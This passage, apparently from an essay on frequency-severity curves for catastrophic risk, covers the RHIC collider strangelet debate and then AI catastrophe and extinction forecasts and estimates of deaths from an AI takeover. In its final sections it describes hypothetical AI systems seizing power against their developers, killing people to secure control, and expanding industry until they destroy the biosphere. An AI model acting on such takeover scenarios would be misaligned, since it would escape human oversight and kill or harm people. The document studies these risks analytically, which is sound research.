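| Supernovae | Destruction takes up to billions of years | 2 × 10^(−6) | 12,000 |

The supernova bounds have a gap too. A strangelet that lasted a ten-millionth of a second or a little longer could come to rest in the Earth and start to grow, but in space it would decay long before a star formed. Jaffe and colleagues thought this scenario contrived, but they admitted that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" and relied on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, notes that flaws in the astronomical bounds do not affect the theoretical arguments.

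### Kent's argument

The last column of the table multiplies each bound by 6 billion, the world population at the time. This is the first step of the argument in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000). Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, was responding to how the physicists had first described their bounds. In their original report, the Brookhaven reviewers said that a bound of 1 in 10,000, derived under one set of assumptions, left "a comfortable margin of error". At that bound, the expected toll is 600,000 deaths. After Kent objected, the reviewers removed the phrase, tightened the bound tenfold, and stated that they would not try to decide what an acceptable limit was.

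To justify measuring the risk by expected deaths, Kent assumed that society is risk-neutral or risk-averse, and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. It follows that a 2 × 10^(−8) chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. He asked readers to suppose that RHIC was certain to kill a known number of people, and guessed that most would accept no more than about ten deaths. The government would not have authorised a machine that was certain to kill 120. The risk could be called negligible only if the expected toll were far below one death, so p would have to be far below 1 in 6 billion.

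Kent next compared the collider with radiation policy. Under the nuclear waste rules of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, an accident that would kill about five people should have a probability of no more than 1 in a million per year. Scaling in proportion from 5 deaths to 6 billion gives a limit of about 10^(−15) per year, and Kent wanted p to be far below even that. The main supernova bound, 2 × 10^(−9) per year, is 2 million times higher than the scaled limit.

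This is a criterion line with slope −1, drawn through a stricter point than HSE's. At five deaths, the British line for industrial sites allows 1 in 500 per year, so Kent's line is 2,000 times lower. His starting point is open to question because the Board's rules protect the group most exposed to a site, typically a few to a few hundred people, and the figure of five deaths is Kent's estimate of how many an accident would kill. With 100 deaths, the limit on extinction would rise to about 2 × 10^(−14), still far lower than the astronomical evidence can establish.

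His last step counts people not yet born. If 10 billion people, each living 100 years, occupy the Earth for the next billion years, there will be 10^17 future lives. This is about 10 million times the number of people alive now, so the limit falls from 10^(−15) to 10^(−22) per year. At W, the Dutch line reaches almost the same level, 1.6 × 10^(−23), only because its slope is steep.

### Replies to Kent

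Alvaro De Rújula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent answered mainly with sarcasm, but De Rújula's reaction is understandable. A 2 × 10^(−8) chance of death is about an American's yearly risk of being killed by a shark, which few people worry about. The multiplication also gives 120 deaths, when the experiment would kill either everyone or no one. But Kent's comparison assumes only that a small chance of a huge loss is at least as bad as its average, and anyone who rejects that premise has to explain why a risk should count for less when everyone shares the same fate.

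A better objection is that Kent weighs the risk of the experiment without its benefits. He accepts part of this, since a discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10^(−15). A limit that strict could therefore be too cautious. But people who say no to the question about 120 certain deaths know what the collider is for, so their answer already takes the benefits into account. Benefits could also make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, and the public had heard that the risk was "negligible".

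Others told Kent that such limits would stop all progress. He replied that nobody had seriously tried to lower the bounds for RHIC, and that further theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered them a great deal.

People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is lower than the natural risk from asteroids. A 10 km asteroid hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so if one such impact in ten would kill everyone, the natural risk is about 10^(−9) per year. The main supernova bound is twice this limit. The 10^(−5) bound from the Moon works out to 10^(−6) per year, which is 1,000 times the limit.

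Kent saw no reason why one risk should justify another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out how many die naturally. He added that the risk from asteroids is not unavoidable, since people can search for them and might deflect them. Surveys have since ruled out most large asteroids, so a test tied to the known danger would now be much stricter than in 2000, even though the surveys have nothing to do with colliders. Like a separate limit for each company, the test also lets the total risk grow with the number of technologies that pass. Kent conceded that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable, and left the matter open.

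### A bound is not an estimate

The figures of 120 and 60,000 are upper limits, because the evidence from the Moon and the stars is compatible with any p from zero up to the bound. Kent used the bounds as a worst case and wrote that p is exactly zero if current theory is right. If someone offers a bound as the only reassurance, the test is whether one would go ahead knowing that p equalled it.

Jaffe and colleagues also made something closer to an estimate. They took the rate at which lower-energy collisions build small nuclei out of loose particles and extrapolated it to a strangelet the size of a neon nucleus with a charge of −1. Even if such a strangelet can exist, the estimated rate is one per 10^46 collisions, or p of about 2 × 10^(−35) for RHIC's lifetime. This is more than 29 orders of magnitude below the weakest numerical bound from the Moon. An F-N plot that showed either value as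 a plain horizontal line would mislead. The bound belongs on the plot as the top of a range that extends down to zero.

The lunar bounds are also less firm than they look. They assume a danger level at which the Moon would have met one fatal strangelet on average, and at that level it would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. To rule out a danger level with 95% confidence, the bounds must be about three times higher, which raises the weakest numerical one to 3 in 100,000. Kent suspected that a similar point had misled the reviewers. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon's chance of survival would have been about e^(−10,000), which makes its survival seem like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster, the Moon's chance would have been 37%.

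Dar and colleagues made a related mistake when they concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At their bound, a run that long would produce one killer strangelet on average, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

RHIC's own record adds very little evidence about the risk. It first collided gold in 2000 and delivered its last beams in February 2026 (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026, *The many lives of RHIC*). WSHU (2026), a public radio station, puts the total at over 300 trillion collisions, but this can't be compared with the planned 200 billion gold collisions because RHIC also collided protons. If p had been 10^(−5), the Earth would still have had a 99.999% chance of surviving. In the version of the scenario in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the strange matter grows inside the Earth for many years before it overtakes the planet, so the Earth's survival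 since 2000 would not settle the question even if p had been large.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate of 2 × 10^(−35) would satisfy every limit discussed so far, Kent's included. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why nobody should believe it as it stands. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability that matters is

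P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report calculates only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In the paper's example, the report puts this at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore contributes one in a million to P(X), which is nearly all of it.

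With the same two allowances and a population of 8 billion, other calculated values come out as follows.

| Calculated probability, P(X\|A) | Probability after allowing for error, P(X) | Expected deaths as calculated | Expected deaths after allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 10^(−3) | 8 million | 8 million |
| 10^(−6) | 2 × 10^(−6) | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 10^(−9) | 1.001 × 10^(−6) | 8 | 8,008 |
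| 10^(−12) | 10^(−6) | 0.008 | 8,000 |
| 2 × 10^(−35) | 10^(−6) | almost 0 | 8,000 |

Once the calculated probability falls below about one in a million, lowering it further doesn't change where the plateau should be drawn. Plateaus drawn at 10^(−12) and 10^(−35) should both be at 10^(−6). They could be lowered if there were better reasons to trust the argument, or to think the world safe if the argument fails.

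An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical research in which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They count about 30 steps in the supernova argument, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in that argument: people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a record of survival even if most planets had been destroyed. They corrected for this and obtained a bound of 10^(−12) per year, which depends on a new argument with its own chance of error.

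The weak part of the method is P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. Jaffe and colleagues had already pointed out that finding a hole in one of their own bounds does not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Even if the Moon argument fails, strange matter may still be unstable. Someone persuaded by this might put P(X|not A) at one in a million, which lowers the floor to 10^(−9), still 800 times the British limit at W.

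Independent arguments lower the floor faster because, like independent safeguards, they rarely all fail together. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider for building its case this way. The study argues that such black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, natural black holes of this kind would already have destroyed dense stars. For RHIC, Kent doubted that the theoretical and astronomical arguments were independent, because the astronomical bounds also rely on theory.

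Critics might object that the method would make even dropping a pencil look dangerous, since nobody can show with certainty that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. That reply works for pencils, but it is less clear whether it applies to a collider, which has a proposed mechanism for disaster, though one that depends on several unlikely conditions. The floor under the plateau is a judgement about how surprised one would be to find the physicists wrong.

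A pure point mass makes this judgement especially hard to check. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk model against the smaller, more common disasters it predicts. Reactor engineers could compare their fault trees with minor failures. The strangelet scenario predicts no minor disasters, so only the event itself would reveal an error in p.

### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, a senior scientist in the American atomic bomb project, is said to have set a limit in advance on the risk of extinction he would accept. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had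 been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

Compton's figure may be worthless. The Los Alamos report on ignition, by Teller and two colleagues, contains no probability, and Kent could find nothing in it from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theorists, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up "off the top of his head", and told the journalist John Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. The number also varies between accounts, and Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million. In the figure's favour, Kent notes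 that Compton never corrected Buck's account, although it made him look as if he had gambled with the human race.

Bethe's own view was that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In the terms of Ord and colleagues, this sets P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, at zero but leaves open P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound. The Los Alamos report was less certain and allowed that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than the ones it analysed. Los Alamos scientists later overlooked a reaction in another calculation. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had missed the contribution of one form of lithium.

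With 8 billion people, Compton's limit of three in a million amounts to 24,000 expected deaths, and it is 3 billion times Kent's yearly limit of 10^(−15). Compton was weighing the risk against the prospect of a German bomb, a consideration that didn't apply to RHIC. His is also the only one of these limits that a single good argument could meet under the table's illustrative error rates, which put the floor at one in a million.

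### The last one percent

All of these figures except Kent's limit of 10^(−22) are based only on the deaths of everyone now alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than those deaths alone. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the wars was far greater, because only the second would end a history that might otherwise continue for a very long time.

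By Kent's numbers, a war that kills everyone causes 80 million more deaths than a war that kills 99% of people. It also prevents 10^17 future lives if the survivors of the 99% war would have rebuilt. A 99% disaster would then have to be more than 10 million times as likely as extinction for its expected loss to be as large. The gap is smaller if a 99% loss might itself prevent recovery. If the survivors had a 1% chance of dying out, the expected loss of future lives from the 99% war would be a hundredth of the loss from extinction.

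The size of the jump depends on a guess about how long humanity would otherwise last. If the guess is another 10,000 years instead of a billion, the same calculation gives 10^12 future lives, about 125 times the present population, and Kent's adjustment shrinks from seven orders of magnitude to two.

Some people reject the adjustment. They argue that nobody is deprived by never having been born, so extinction harms the people it kills and perhaps those who would have wanted descendants, but not the unborn. Kent admits that he can't say clearly who is harmed when future people are never born. He finds some support for the adjustment in the radiation rules, which give people in the future at least as much protection as people now. But those rules protect whoever is alive when the waste leaks, so one can accept them without caring whether anyone will be alive then. Even without the adjustment,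 Kent's limit of 10^(−15) still stands, because it is based only on the people now alive. Kent thought that the majority's view should decide the policy, but that too few people had debated the question for anyone to know what that view was.

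## Forecasts that separate AI catastrophe from AI extinction

Extinction from AI has no counterpart to the collisions on the Moon that physicists could count when they assessed the collider, so the numbers on a plot have to come from people's judgement. Most surveys ask for a single probability of disaster, which gives one point at best. A survey that asks the same people about two death tolls gives two points on an F-N curve. Dividing the probability of the higher toll by the probability of the lower one gives the share of catastrophes at least as bad as the lower toll that would also reach the higher one. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI kills at least 800 million people. If they give 9% to the death of everyone, their curve is almost flat between the two tolls. If they give 0.1%, nearly every such catastrophe they expect would leave survivors.

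Such forecasts usually cover decades, so an analyst has to convert them to yearly rates before plotting them, but the conversion hardly changes the ratio between the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about two death tolls in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics, and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the two group sizes the other way round, but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters.)

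Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages, with prizes for good explanations. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to score them, so FRI graded the long-range questions by "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the others would forecast and scored higher the closer they came.

"Catastrophe" meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. With a population of 8 billion, those thresholds are 800 million and just under 8 billion deaths. The table shows the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of the roughly 30 participants who were AI experts.

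| Forecasters | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Judging by these medians, both groups expected most catastrophes to stop short of extinction. For 2100, they disagreed much more about the height of the curve than about its shape. The experts' probability of extinction is eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups' ratios of extinction to catastrophe are close. These ratios rise with time, perhaps because participants thought that early AI systems might start a war or a pandemic, but that only far more capable ones could kill nearly everyone.

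On logarithmic axes, the line between the two points for 2100 has a slope of about −0.75 for the superforecasters and −0.6 for the experts, close to the slopes of the asteroid example and of the power laws fitted to wars. Under the two-outcome view, the line would be almost flat. There is still a lump of probability at the end of the curve, because the experts give a 3% chance that at most 5,000 people survive.

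AI looks more unusual beside the other hazards in the tournament. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament.

| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

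The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The frequency-severity curves for the two risks therefore cross somewhere between 800 million and 8 billion deaths.

### What may lie between the two points

The experts' medians imply a 9% chance of a catastrophe with at least 5,000 survivors, but don't show how many people it would kill. If it killed 800 million, it would add 72 million expected deaths to the 240 million from extinction. If it killed nearly everyone, it would add about 720 million. Extinction could therefore account for between 25% and 77% of the expected deaths.

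Participants' reasons for doubting extinction suggest very high death tolls in at least some scenarios. Hadshar reports that several teams argued an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's limit for extinction. Another compared such people to raccoons, which a hostile AI would also have no reason to wipe out. If AI killed everyone outside the Sahara, the toll would be 7.998 billion, which looks the same as extinction on the plot. So someone who thinks extinction is unlikely for this reason can still expect a curve that is flat almost to the end.

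Other participants described ways remote people would die too. An AI might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. These scenarios belong at the full world population on the severity axis, since living far from cities offers no protection from a change in the atmosphere or climate.

The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, comes closer to addressing the shape of the curve directly. It includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if it happens, will reduce the human population by at least 95%. At one point the forecast was 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%. It was 22% in August 2025, and another snapshot of the site shows 30%. A 95% loss would leave 400 million people alive, so these figures overstate the chance that such a catastrophe would cause extinction. They also vary too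 much to establish the shape of the curve, since 13% would mean a steep drop and 86% nearly a plateau.

### A ratio of medians is not a median ratio

The ratios of 18% and 25% are calculated from group medians, so they may not describe any particular forecaster. Suppose three people give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction probabilities of 0.9%, 0.1% and 10%. The median extinction probability is 0.9% and the median catastrophe probability is 10%, a ratio of 9%. But their individual ratios are 90%, 1% and 50%, with a median of 50%. Many participants in the tournament could therefore have held something close to the two-outcome view without the group medians showing it.

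The remedy is to calculate each person's ratio and then take the median, which requires the individual forecasts and not just the published medians. FRI used this method in 2026 for a different pair of questions, to find how much of the total risk of global catastrophe its experts attributed to AI.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower ratios. In the top fifth of each group, the medians for 2100 imply ratios of about 5% for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts, though the expert figure comes from five people. Hadshar cautions that skill at predicting other forecasters may not carry over to predicting the distant future.

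Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how a survey asks for them. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when answering in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants. Even a much weaker effect could distort the ratio if it lowered the extinction forecast more than the catastrophe forecast.

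The groups' track records so far also don't show which one to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the groups about equally accurate overall. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts.

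### The plateau in the 2008 survey

An older survey does show a plateau for AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked people at a conference in Oxford for the chance that various hazards would kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. These are some of the medians.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion |
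|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

AI was the only one of the survey's eight hazards with the same median forecast for a billion deaths as for extinction. Taken literally, this makes its curve flat between those two points. The curve for natural pandemics starts six times higher and falls a thousandfold over the same range.

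The AI row shouldn't be read too literally, because people who answer such questions like round numbers. Someone torn between 4% and 6% may well write 5% in both boxes. The warning about medians applies here too. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution, partly because they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The war row isn't strictly an F-N curve, because it adds up the deaths in every war before 2100, while an F-N curve counts each event separately.

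The 2008 and 2022 surveys asked different people, so the drop in the ratio from 100% to about 20% may not reflect a change of opinion. Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The 2022 tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI agents now complete work that the systems of that time could not attempt.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

FRI has since started a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, FRI used it to ask about AI disasters of two sizes, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%.

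The panel considered two scenarios when forecasting whether an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| By | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | AI experts in the 2022 tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
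| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% |

The forecasts for 2050 imply a flat curve. The death toll grows 16-million-fold, from 50 to 800 million, but the probability falls only 12- to 62-fold, from 62% to between 1% and 5%. A power law with the slope found for wars would fall about 20,000-fold over the same range. The comparison is rough. Some of the 62% is for events that cost money but kill nobody, and excluding them would make the curve even flatter. But the forecasts give the probability of at least one event, so five small disasters count the same as one, which hides part of the drop in frequency.

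This supports one half of the two-outcome view, that medium-sized AI disasters are unlikely compared with enormous ones. It doesn't test the other half, because FRI did not ask about extinction. Applying the tournament's 25% ratio of extinction to catastrophe to the 10% forecast for 2100 gives a 2.5% chance of extinction under rapid progress, but that assumes the new panel would give the same ratio as the old one.

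A larger survey has more severity levels but groups all the worst outcomes together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to divide their probabilities among five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks over the next five years. The top level starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. For "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, experts gave that level a 21.5% probability if governments and companies took no new precautions.

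That 21.5% can't go on an F-N plot, even at a million deaths, because some of it may be for financial losses or the collapse of democracy. It also includes extinction. The rubric published by MIT FutureTech describes top-level physical harm as more than a million deaths "or existential threat to humanity", so a disaster that kills two million people gets the same score as one that kills 8 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally bad. This may not matter much for ranking 24 risks, but a separate level for extinction would have given the two points needed for a ratio.

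### Figures that combine death with loss of control

Other surveys have no separate figure for death. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control of their future, which may happen without anyone dying. In that case N is zero and the event doesn't appear on an F-N plot. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another thought that disempowerment would probably lead to extinction. A person who answered 25% could therefore put the chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 25%.

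Broad categories can also hide disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. By the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. For a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, which included large falls in population and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The longer period explains some of the convergence, since the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world much later. But a plot of deaths can't use the wider figures, because they include outcomes in which people are miserable but nobody is killed.

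"P(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI disaster, also refers to different outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use it for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That phrase doesn't specify a death toll, so his estimate can't be placed on the horizontal axis. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given figures of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

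### One estimate that can be plotted

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more specific figure in September 2026, after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a reply reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger agreed that "AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" but gave no probability, so his statement can't be plotted.

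Hubinger's estimate can be plotted as a point because it includes a death toll, a period and a probability. The point belongs at world population and 10% per decade, with an upward arrow because he said "more than". His estimate also implies at least a 10% chance per decade of an AI disaster exceeding any smaller toll. It doesn't determine the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk, which could be anywhere from just over 10%, if he thinks a catastrophe is almost certain, to 100%, if he expects AI to kill either everyone or hardly anyone.

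This estimate is also one person's view, and the plot should label it that way. For a population of 8 billion, it implies more than 800 million expected deaths over ten years. Grilo's upper limit of one in a million for the same outcome and period implies 8,000.

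## Estimates of how many people die if AI takes over

Hubinger's estimate fixes only one end of a curve. Drawing the rest requires working out what would kill people after they lost control, and whether anything would stop the deaths before everyone died. A few writers have tried this for the extreme case, an AI takeover, in which AI systems that go badly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. They disagree about how many people would die, and about whether the middle of the curve is empty, as the two-outcome view requires.

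### Greenblatt's three causes of death

The most detailed estimate is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if AI takes over. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average, so the expected toll is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or roughly half of everyone alive. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

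His definitions are broader than those of an F-N curve. "Death" includes altering people against their will so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying. "Extinction" means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years, so the deaths need not come from one event in one year.

Greenblatt considers three causes.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance that everyone dies | Expected share of people killed |
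|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Violence during the takeover | not given | 5% | 25% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | not given |

AI-run factories and power plants might multiply until they boiled the oceans or stripped the biosphere for materials, killing people as a by-product.

The figures for violence assume that expansion has not already killed everyone. An AI might kill people to make a takeover more likely to succeed or to secure its power afterwards, and failed attempts might kill many more. Greenblatt thinks violence could kill most people or almost nobody. He expects more deaths from a weaker AI, because it would find it harder to win without killing.

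Training could give an AI the goal of killing people. People appear throughout training data, so an AI might end up with odd goals concerning them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

If the three causes are independent, humanity's chance of avoiding extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of extinction, close to his rounded 25%.

In the comments on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), a user called Linch objected to the 35% average. He found a death rate anywhere near 35% implausible and thought that under 5% or over 95% was more likely, even in a very violent takeover. Greenblatt's headline figures are compatible with the two-outcome view, because the average can be 35% without the death rate in any single case being close to that. If 97% of people died in 35 out of every 100 non-extinction cases and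 1% died in the other 65, the average would still be about 35%.

His breakdown of industrial expansion is less compatible with it. Of the 30% expected deaths, 15 points come from extinction and 7 from a 10% chance that most people die but some survive. The remaining 75% of cases contribute about 7 more, which means that an average of about 9% of humanity, or 750 million people, die in each. There could still be two clusters within these cases, but Greenblatt describes them as ones where "only a smaller fraction die".

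### How little it might cost to spare people

In Greenblatt's account, an AI's expansion kills everyone unless the AI has some reason to keep people alive. He argues that extinction is not near-certain mainly because even a very weak reason could be enough. Moving people into shelters would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the AI planned to use the resources of other galaxies, the delay would reduce the total it could eventually reach by less than a billionth.

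Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least this much motive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered greatly to it. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to risk the delay. Or the AI might never act on its motive, as people and organisations often neglect easy, low-priority tasks. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that people are safe from expansion. He raises this to about 75%, because some AIs might care much more and others might not want to expand quickly.

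The AI's motive for keeping humans alive could be slight concern for them, or trade. Other civilisations might offer the AI something in return for sparing humans, including civilisations it could never contact but whose behaviour it could predict. In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt guessed that trade accounted for about 60% of the motive. Trade is the weakest part of the argument, since it depends on aliens or distant AIs that care whether humans survive.

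One commenter objected that an AI that cares slightly about people wouldn't necessarily give up even a small share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, and an AI might always find a better use for it. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large the total. He thought that people often have this attitude, and that few would kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. It is an open question whether training would produce the same attitude in an AI, and his 85% assumes that either training or trade usually would.

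Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that outcome is about as certain as a person losing to a top chess program. Soares told Greenblatt that any weak preference an AI had about humans would probably be distorted, and that the beings who best satisfied it would probably not be the people now alive. He acknowledged that an AI might sell copies of people to aliens, but thought most versions of this would involve what most people call death. He and Greenblatt agree that, at best, survivors would live like zoo animals.

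The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, he estimated that all of current civilisation needs about 1 part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. He gives humanity a better than 50% chance, and perhaps 80% or more, of surviving beyond 2100 if AI disempowers it.

MacAskill's figure concerns the survival of the species, which a million people in shelters could ensure. A weak motive to preserve the species could therefore lower the point mass at world population but shift most of the probability removed from it to just left of that point, where nearly everyone still dies.

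### Levin's two clusters

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt that he expected either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

| Outcome | Chance | Deaths out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% die | 63% | fewer than 80 million |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% | 80 million to 7.92 billion |
| Extinction, or a tiny captive remnant | 29% | 8 billion, or nearly |

These figures cover all outcomes of superintelligence, including those without a takeover, so they aren't directly comparable to Greenblatt's. Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over.

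He doesn't show how he reached 89%, but the table gives that number if takeovers happen only in the lower two rows, which have a combined chance of 37%. If an average of half of all people die in the middle row, the expected share killed in a takeover is (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37, or 89%. On this reading, a takeover has a 78% chance of causing extinction or leaving a tiny remnant, and a 22% chance of killing between 1% and 99% of people. Levin's low-death cluster would then consist almost entirely of futures in which AI never takes over, whereas Greenblatt expects many takeovers that kill few people.

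Levin's figures still imply a very flat curve at the right-hand end. The probability falls from 37% at 80 million deaths to 29% at 7.92 billion, a drop of about a fifth over a 99-fold range. By contrast, the AI experts' medians in the 2022 tournament fell by three quarters over a tenfold range.

### Would people fight to the end?

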